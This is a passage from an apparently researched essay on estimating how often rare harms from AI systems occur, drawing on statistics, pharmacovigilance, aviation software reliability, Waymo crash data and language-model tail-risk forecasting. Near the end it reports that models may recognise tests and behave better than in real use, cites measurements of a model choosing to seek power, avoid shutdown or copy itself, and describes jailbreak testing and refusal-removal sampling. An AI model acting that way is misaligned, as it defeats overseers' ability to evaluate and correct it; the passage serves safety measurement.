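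Language models can read a million conversations a day, far more than people can. Pinterest's system already labels more than a million items a day. At that scale, the main problem becomes the model's false positives. A false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 conversations a day alongside the four or five real cases, and people would have to check them all. Dobi and colleagues warn that the labeller's false positives matter far more than its misses, as with Axelsson's intrusion detectors.

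A high agreement rate with human labels is weak evidence that a labeller is accurate on live traffic if the sample, like the balanced test sets described earlier, contains far more harm than live traffic does. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of signs of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, reports that a language model agreed with a human annotator on 92.4% of labels, but it used a sample of this kind. Pinterest deals with this problem by checking its labeller on a random part of the daily sample it uses for the estimate.

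### Selective labels

So far, "harmful" has described conversations that a careful reader would recognise as harmful. Often, though, the company wants to know whether somebody would have been hurt. Once it blocks or bans a user, nobody can find out what that user would have done with the AI's help.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, no one can observe whether he would have skipped the hearing or committed another crime, which are the outcomes courts want their risk scores to predict.

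Suppose a company reviews 10,000 worrying accounts, bans 1,000 and leaves 9,000 alone. Five of the 9,000 users later attack someone. If none of the banned users would have attacked anyone, the base rate among worrying accounts is 5 in 10,000. If all of them would have, it is 1,005 in 10,000. The company can't narrow this range, which spans a factor of about 200, from its data alone. It can narrow the range by using common sense, since hardly anyone believes that all 1,000 were would-be attackers, but then the estimate comes from judgement.

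A standard remedy for incomplete samples is to give extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such methods often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. If a company bans every user above a certain score, it has no similar users left to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts decide consistently, which helps only if the experts are right.

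*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs two strong assumptions to get an exact estimate instead of a range. The decision must depend only on recorded information and chance, and every kind of case must have some chance of being allowed and some chance of being blocked. A company could arrange this for mild harms by letting through a small random share of borderline cases and watching what happens. It can't do that with someone who may be making a weapon, so the base rate is hardest to learn for the harms that companies block most strictly.

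### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

The best-known attempt to measure a base rate for a chatbot is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside mental health experts review them, and estimated how often such conversations occur in live traffic. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure used to calculate the head counts in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

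| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

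These harms are hundreds of times more common than anything in the running example. A random sample of a million users would include about 700 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is enough to estimate a rate, but it is hard to decide which users count. OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis that "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve. It acknowledges in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

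OpenAI gives neither error rate, and doesn't say whether it corrected for them. If 0.07% is the share of users that its system flagged, and the sensitivity is 90%, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true share of about 0.067%, or 530,000 people, when the false positive rate is 0.01% of users. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the true share would be about 0.022%, or 180,000 people, and with 0.07% there might be no true cases. If a single message is enough to flag someone, the system would reach a false positive rate of 0.05% by wrongly flagging only 1 in 100,000 harmless messages from users who send 50 a week. The true figures could also be higher, because the system could be missing many people who hide their distress or express it in unusual ways.

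OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. The clinicians weren't judging whether users were ill, so their agreement rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the prevalence estimates. OpenAI based those estimates on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse.

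Two later publications add little about the base rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gave early results from live use on how often two new models responded badly to users in distress. Bad responses were so rare, and the trials so small, that OpenAI had high statistical confidence in only one of six comparisons with the previous models. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new prevalence figures. Anyone who multiplies the old percentages by the new number of users assumes that neither the users nor the model has changed.

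### Signals from incident reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients report only some side effects, and nobody knows what fraction, so regulators can't get the base rate of a side effect by counting reports. They can still check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is that share divided by the reaction's share of the reports about all other drugs.

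In 2001, British researchers published a rule that counts a "signal" when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared, which measures how far the counts depart from chance, is at least 4. They tried it on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further investigation. A European study registered with the medicines agency EMA instead requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1.

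An AI company could apply the same rules to complaints about its models. Say it has received 400 complaints about a new model, 12 of them about encouragement of self-harm, and 8,000 about its older models, 60 of them about self-harm. The shares are 3% and 0.75%, so the PRR is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{12/400}{60/8000} = 4$$

Chi-squared is above 20 and the confidence interval's lower bound is about 2.2, so the result counts as a signal under both rules. The calculation doesn't use the number of conversations or the share of harmed users who complain.

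The PRR can mislead when other complaints change. If the new model were much better at everything else and drew only 100 complaints in all, the same 12 would give a PRR of 16, even though it had harmed no more people. A news story about chatbots and self-harm could prompt more complaints about whichever model is newest. And if every model encourages self-harm equally often, the PRR is about 1 and no signal appears, however serious the problem is.

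To use this method, a company would need an easy way to report harm, fixed categories of harm, and a record of which model each report concerns. Pooling reports across companies would help reveal problems that all of one company's models share. But pooling would not help with harms that users don't want to report, such as a model helping them with a weapon. Even for ordinary rule-breaking content, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and how often people saw that content.

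### Tests that allow repeated looks

Vaccine monitors often want to know quickly whether a side effect has become more common. If they test each month's data separately at the usual 5% level, they have a 46% chance of at least one false signal in a year, even if nothing has changed. Sequential tests set a stricter limit in advance to allow for the repeated testing.

A common one is the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, at each look the monitor calculates how much better the data fit the most likely increased rate than the old rate, and raises a signal if the logarithm of that ratio exceeds a critical value. For rare events, with *c* cases so far and μ expected at the old rate, the logarithm is

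$$\text{LLR} = \mu - c + c \ln\frac{c}{\mu}$$

when *c* is greater than μ, and zero otherwise.

Suppose an AI company has confirmed an average of two serious incidents a month. It launches a new model and plans to check after one, two and three months. With a critical value of 2 for the LLR, it raises a signal if the running total reaches 6 at the first check, 9 at the second or 12 at the third. The chance of a false signal over the three months is about 4%. If the company confirms four incidents in the first month, the LLR is 0.77 and monitoring continues. Five more in the second month bring the total to 9 and the LLR to 2.30, so the company investigates. If the new model had doubled the rate, the company would have about a 59% chance of noticing within three months.

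The company doesn't need to know how many incidents it misses, as long as it keeps missing the same share, but it needs a reliable starting rate. Researchers monitoring COVID-19 vaccines in Korea first estimated how often each condition normally occurs, then tested every month for an increase, according to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on data from about eight million insured Americans. MaxSPRT detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no signal for two drugs chosen as harmless comparisons. The results are encouraging, though five drugs is a small test.

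Changes in record-keeping can ruin the comparison. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health providers, has used such tests since 2005, according to the review *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. While developing them, its researchers tried out their data on an old whooping cough vaccine that earlier studies had linked to more seizures than its replacement. The old vaccine unexpectedly looked safer instead. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over time, most likely because the network had become better at collecting data. An AI company that improved its detector while launching a new model would make the new model look more dangerous in the same way. It could avoid this by continuing to count with the old detector while also running the new one.

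Relabelling old conversations causes a related problem. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that standard sequential tests assume the data used in earlier looks never change. A company that revises its definition of an incident in month two therefore can't keep using the same critical value.

An AI company comparing observed incidents with an expected count would have to adjust the expected count for growth in use, because a product with twice as many conversations should produce about twice as many incidents. Vaccine monitors can check medical records to see whether a vaccinated person later fell ill, but AI companies mostly see only the conversation. For harms that happen afterwards, they would need data from hospitals, police or the users themselves. If a harm has never occurred, there is no starting rate to compare with.

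## What does a record without incidents prove?

Even when a harm has never occurred, a company knows how many times it could have. That count sets an upper limit on the base rate. The limit is often much higher than people expect, and it holds only if future use resembles the cases the company counted.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company runs *n* test conversations that resemble real ones, and none of them goes wrong. If each has the same independent chance *p* of going wrong, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

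$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Ten thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. In the running example, with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1 million, the company needs 3 million clean tests. For 1 in 100 million, it needs 300 million, or as many conversations as it handles in three days.

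The figure of 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be far lower. But 10,000 tests can't show that it is. They would come out clean about 99% of the time at a base rate of 1 in 1 million and 99.99% of the time at 1 in 100 million, so a clean result is almost no evidence for one rate over the other. Three million clean tests would be good evidence for the lower rate, because that result would be about 20 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

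A company can feasibly run three million chatbot conversations, because it can run many at once, but a human or automated grader also has to read them. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, people have to check about 3,000 flags before the company can say it found no failures.

### Failure rates too low to test

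Aircraft makers must meet a far stricter target, commonly less than one catastrophic failure in 1 billion hours for critical flight systems. Under the rule of three, supporting that figure takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on a single machine. Two papers from 1993 argued that no testing method, however clever, can demonstrate such a low failure rate in a practical amount of time.

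In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

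They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For six experimental programs, they calculated that testers would have to remove between 9 and 58 bugs before the trend reached the target, and that finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, a system that runs once a second has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. To show that the versions fail independently, testers would have to observe how often they fail together, but joint failures are as rare as the system failure the testers are trying to rule out. Butler and Finelli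 cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI company also assumes independence when it multiplies the error rates of two detectors.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test implies about the future. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, and the system then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

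$$P(\text{no failure}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without an incident, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of running 1 billion more hours without an incident, it must first run 1 billion hours without one.

An engineer who starts with more confidence in a system can finish with more, but that confidence then comes mostly from the engineer's prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure. They find that to conclude it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, someone must have believed almost exactly that before the test began.

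Very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention that US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can know software is this reliable until many copies have been in use for a long time. One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which forced them to add separate safety systems.

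Later writers took figures like this as a fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never set a fixed limit, because the limit depends on how much testing someone has the resources to do. They also noted that cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt is now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

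AI companies are in that position. Butler and Finelli's flight system was allowed to fail on at most about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs, while the harms in the running example occur in 1 in 10⁶ to 1 in 10⁸ conversations. A company can run enough tests to detect harms at those rates, but it is hard to make the tests realistic.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the AI systems with the best record of this kind. In 2013, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse. The rule of three gives the answer:

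$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for demonstrating a 20% improvement. Even then, a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only about an even chance of passing the test. The paper argues that such calculations rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. Exact Poisson limits, the usual tool for small counts, show how much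 each death adds to the required distance.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has driven about the minimum distance given by Kalra and Paddock. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to data it announced in September. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

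| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The injury result is very strong because it rests on nearly 200 crashes and outsiders have found similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the US road-safety institute IIHS, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

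The 95% reduction in serious crashes is fairly well supported, even though it is based on only about three cases. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure. The count could still rise, because Waymo lists a crash as unknown in this category until it has the police report.

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately, and it groups them with serious injuries. Its record includes a death. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park. The rider landed in front of another car and died in hospital. Even if that were the only death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to pass Kalra and Paddock's test. A fleet with the same death rate as the average American driver would have about a 1 in 5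 chance of driving 271 million miles with at most one death.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo. The national figure divides deaths by the miles all vehicles drive, so a fatal collision between two cars counts once against their combined mileage, while one between a Waymo and another car counts against the Waymo's mileage alone. US police reports list about 1.8 vehicles per crash on average, so an equally safe fleet could look nearly twice as deadly, though the average for fatal crashes may differ.

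Deaths have not necessarily fallen by 95% too. They would have if the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, but Waymo has a different mix of crashes. It has 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a simulation of human drivers' crashes can't include new kinds of crash that only a computer would cause.

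Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than human drivers, but the evidence comes from their injury record and how they drive, because there have been too few deaths so far to tell from deaths alone.

### How much the prior matters

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a company that wants to minimise its expected costs needs an average. To get one, it has to use Bayes' rule to combine the test results with a prior, which is what it believed about the failure rate before testing. Reasonable priors lead to similar averages when the tests produce many failures, but the prior can affect the average more than the test results do when there are none.

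Two standard priors are meant to represent ignorance. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, which the British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed, gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 100%. Its advantage is that the answer doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the rate. After *n* clean tests, the average failure rate is about 1/*n* with the uniform prior and about 1/(2*n*) with the Jeffreys prior. The table compares these priors with that of a company that thinks the two base rates in the running example are equally likely and rules out all others.

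| Prior | Failures a day after 10,000 clean tests | After 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10,000 | 33 |
| Jeffreys | 5,000 | 17 |
| Half on 1 in 1 million, half on 1 in 100 million | 50 | 6 |

After 10,000 tests, the estimates differ by a factor of 200, and the one in the last row is still close to the 50.5 failures a day that the company would have expected with no tests. After 3 million tests, the estimates are within a factor of six and depend mostly on the test results.

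The choice of prior also affects Littlewood and Strigini's even odds. With the Jeffreys prior, a system that has survived for $t_0$ hours has a 71% chance of surviving another $t_0$, and an even chance of surviving another $3t_0$. This makes little difference when the record is too short by a factor of a million. Littlewood and Strigini also tried an even less informative prior, but it can't be used when there are no failures, because the probabilities no longer add up to one.

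A uniform prior on the failure rate is also implausible for a chatbot. It implies a 99% chance, before any testing, that the system goes wrong in more than 1% of conversations, which few people who had used the product would believe. A company that chooses a more optimistic prior has to justify it, and its staff may have a financial interest in the answer.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most assessors can defend some beliefs about a failure rate but not a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability researchers developed after the 1993 papers, uses only the defensible beliefs. It gives the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would produce.

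Suppose an assessor can justify one statement, that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. The company then runs *n* clean tests and wants to know how confident it can be that the rate is at most some higher limit *b*. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε, because that is the highest rate the statement allows there and so gets the least support from a clean record. It puts the rest just above *b*, because among the unacceptable rates that one is the hardest for a clean record to rule out. Bayes' rule then gives

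$$\text{confidence} \geq \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is no more than 1 in 1 million, and the company wants to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. The assessor's confidence that the rate is within that limit is at least 90.8% after 10,000 clean tests, 95.7% after 100,000, and 99.3% after 300,000. The rule of three would require 300,000 clean tests for 95% confidence, so starting from a modest belief that the assessor can defend greatly reduces the testing needed.

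If the company wants to support the limit of 1 in 1 million itself with this method, its guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many clean tests it runs. The remaining 10% of the probability could be on a rate just above 1 in 1 million, which no test could distinguish from the limit. To raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%, the assessor has to defend another belief, for example that a rate so close to the limit is unlikely.

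An assessor who was already 90% sure that a fleet of self-driving cars had at most a tenth of the human death rate would need about 76 million death-free miles, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that the fleet was no worse than human drivers. Justifying the 90% is the hard part. Critics can also fairly object that nobody holds the worst-case prior, so the result may be far too pessimistic. This is less of a problem for a regulator than for a company comparing the costs of two policies, because the company needs a realistic probability.

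### Near misses at nuclear plants

A record without accidents usually contains some near misses, which provide information that a count of zero accidents leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used them since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its staff search plants' event reports for failures that could have been a step towards damaging a reactor core. For each one, they mark the failed equipment as unavailable in a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. The event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in 1 million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

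Suppose a country's reactors run for 1,000 reactor-years without core damage. By the rule of three, the accident rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000 reactor-years. If the regulator found 20 precursors in that time, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the expected number of accidents was 0.02, or one in 50,000 reactor-years. This rate is 150 times lower than that upper limit.

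Nearly all of that improvement comes from the plant model. If the true chance for each precursor is 1 in 100, the estimate is ten times too low, and the clean record would probably not reveal the mistake. The programme can also miss accidents that start with something nobody reports or that follow a path the model leaves out.

Near misses are also useful because they show how an accident could happen. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while the reactor was running at 9% power. Operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor near full power. Operators didn't stop the leak for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

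AI companies have near misses too. For 11 months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractor traffic and, as far as anyone knows, no harm followed. To score that event by the regulator's method, the company would estimate the chance that at least one of the about 50,000 people with access was looking for help with biological weapons, got it, and could have used it.

Suppose a company records 40 safeguard failures in a year and judges that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a serious attack. It should expect 0.04 attacks a year, or one in 25 years, whereas a single year without an attack only rules out a rate above about three a year. But the 1 in 1,000 depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and how much the model would help them. The company can't test this the way a nuclear engineer can often test how frequently a pump or valve fails. Recording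 near misses is still worthwhile, because a rise from 40 failures to 80 is a warning even if the 1 in 1,000 is badly wrong.

### Why clean AI tests count for less

The rule of three assumes that every test is an independent draw from real use and that the failure rate stays the same. Tests of AI systems often violate these assumptions, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't fix this.

The tests may differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment can't be used to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knows how to measure the difference. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are of a kind its developers never thought to test, such as those that continue for weeks, and the model fails in 1 in 1,000 of them. It would fail in 1 in 100,000 conversations overall, or 1,000 a day in the running example. The developers could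 run 300 million tests without a failure and conclude that the rate was at most 1 in 100 million, which is a thousand times too low.

Attackers adapt, so the failure rate isn't constant either. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might appear once a day in ordinary traffic of 100 million conversations. If an attacker finds it and posts it online, and 1,000 people use it the next day, the rate rises about a thousandfold without any change to the model. Butler and Finelli, who were considering software that nobody was trying to break, note that a changing failure rate makes their problem even harder.

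Paid testers who made 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's two-stage classifiers found one serious attack, which gives an upper limit of about 24 serious attacks per million attempts at 95% confidence. That limit applies to attempts like theirs and is weak evidence of what people will try after a year of sharing methods. One attack that works reliably may also be enough to do the damage.

Companies also replace their models every few months, and a clean record is evidence about the model that produced it, not necessarily its replacement. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time. A company that needs 3 million clean tests for one model needs another 3 million for the next, unless it can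 argue that the two are relevantly similar.

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions and defends this as normal practice in road-safety research. Combining them is reasonable for measuring how much harm its cars have prevented so far, but the combined record is weaker evidence about next month's software, for which Waymo relies on a separate safety review before each release. Waymo's total was 127 million miles in September 2025, and it drove more than half of its current total in the following nine months. The record is therefore fairly recent, but it still covers more than one version.

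A company might argue that its methods must work because its last ten models were safe. Littlewood and Strigini analyse this argument too. If somebody starts with a uniform prior on the chance that the method succeeds, after *n* successes in a row the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten safe models therefore leave about an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and a more capable model may differ in ways that affect its safety.

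Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test. Some language models have written in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial, and a model that notices this could behave better in tests than in real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other 10% are informative, so 3 million clean tests count as only 300,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean tests can set an upper limit on the failure rate in real use. The company would also struggle to measure what share of tests the model recognises, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Replaying real conversations makes the tests harder to recognise, but it only covers requests people have already made to an earlier model.

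## Can rare AI failures be forecast before they happen?

Researchers can often measure how close a language model came to failing a test it passed, which a clean result doesn't show. The model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities that its developer can read. Multiplying the probabilities of each piece of an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A developer can therefore calculate that a query has a 1 in 1 million chance of producing a particular bad answer, even though ordinary test runs would almost never show it.

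Forecasts based on such probabilities, or on replays of real conversations, are already useful for failures that occur at least once in about 100,000 responses. They are better than guessing for rarer failures, but published comparisons with live traffic don't cover those.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when the researchers took only the model's most likely answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

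Another model judged which answers were harmful, and the larger figures are sensitive to its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of safe requests would appear to have produced a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Each query has its own probability of a bad answer, and the base rate of bad answers is the average of these probabilities over all the queries people send. A few risky queries can account for most of that average, and a small test set is unlikely to include them.

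### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate how risky the queries missing from the test set are. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the bad behaviour. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest scores. Then they plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries.

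The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. It assumes that the tail, the extreme end of the distribution of scores, has a shape called Gumbel. If *p*ₙ is the elicitation probability that only 1 in *n* queries exceeds, the line implies

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

where the fit determines *C* and *k*. Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has a 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) chance of a bad answer, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a quarter, for a tenfold increase in rarity. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a quarter.

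| How rare the query is | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 340 |
| 1 in 100 million (forecast) | 1 in 27 |

Averaged over all queries, the forecast base rate is about 3 in 100 million. In the running example, that is three bad answers a day if each conversation contains one query. Almost all of the risk comes from queries rarer than any in the test. A thousand ordinary test runs would almost certainly have produced no bad answers.

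Jones and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they had a model write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and measured how likely Claude models were to provide the instructions. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set a model up for a particular job. They then measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked multiple-choice answers in which it would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

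They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of up to 90,000. For the chance of any bad answer, they reused queries to reach sets of up to 500,000. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries influenced the forecast as much as risky ones. The table converts their average errors on misuse into factors, so 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

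| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 320 |

Although the average error was a factor of 50, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of that average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline, which matters because underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates.

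The misuse tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because a single pass through the model is enough to calculate it. But a model can give the same instructions in thousands of other ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. This is encouraging, although those probabilities were much larger and so easier to forecast, and an answer can contain the keyword and still be useless.

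### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer, however it is worded. They make an unsafe copy of the model, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the difference between it and the original, a technique called importance sampling. Pinterest similarly oversamples risky posts and then gives each one less weight.

To make the unsafe copy, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove while the model writes. If *q*(*x*) is the unsafe copy's probability of writing answer *x*, *p*(*x*) is the original model's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *m* answers is

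$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe copy does so 1 time in 10. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful. If each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. If we instead drew 500 answers from the original model, we would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

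If the copy is too unsafe, it writes harmful answers that the original almost never would, and the weights become erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' probabilities, switch back to the original partway through an answer, and use a tenth of the requests to find the best settings. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts.

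That comparison can confirm estimates only down to roughly 1 in 10,000, and it left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, such as a 5 in 1 trillion chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request. That probability is too small to check by ordinary sampling.

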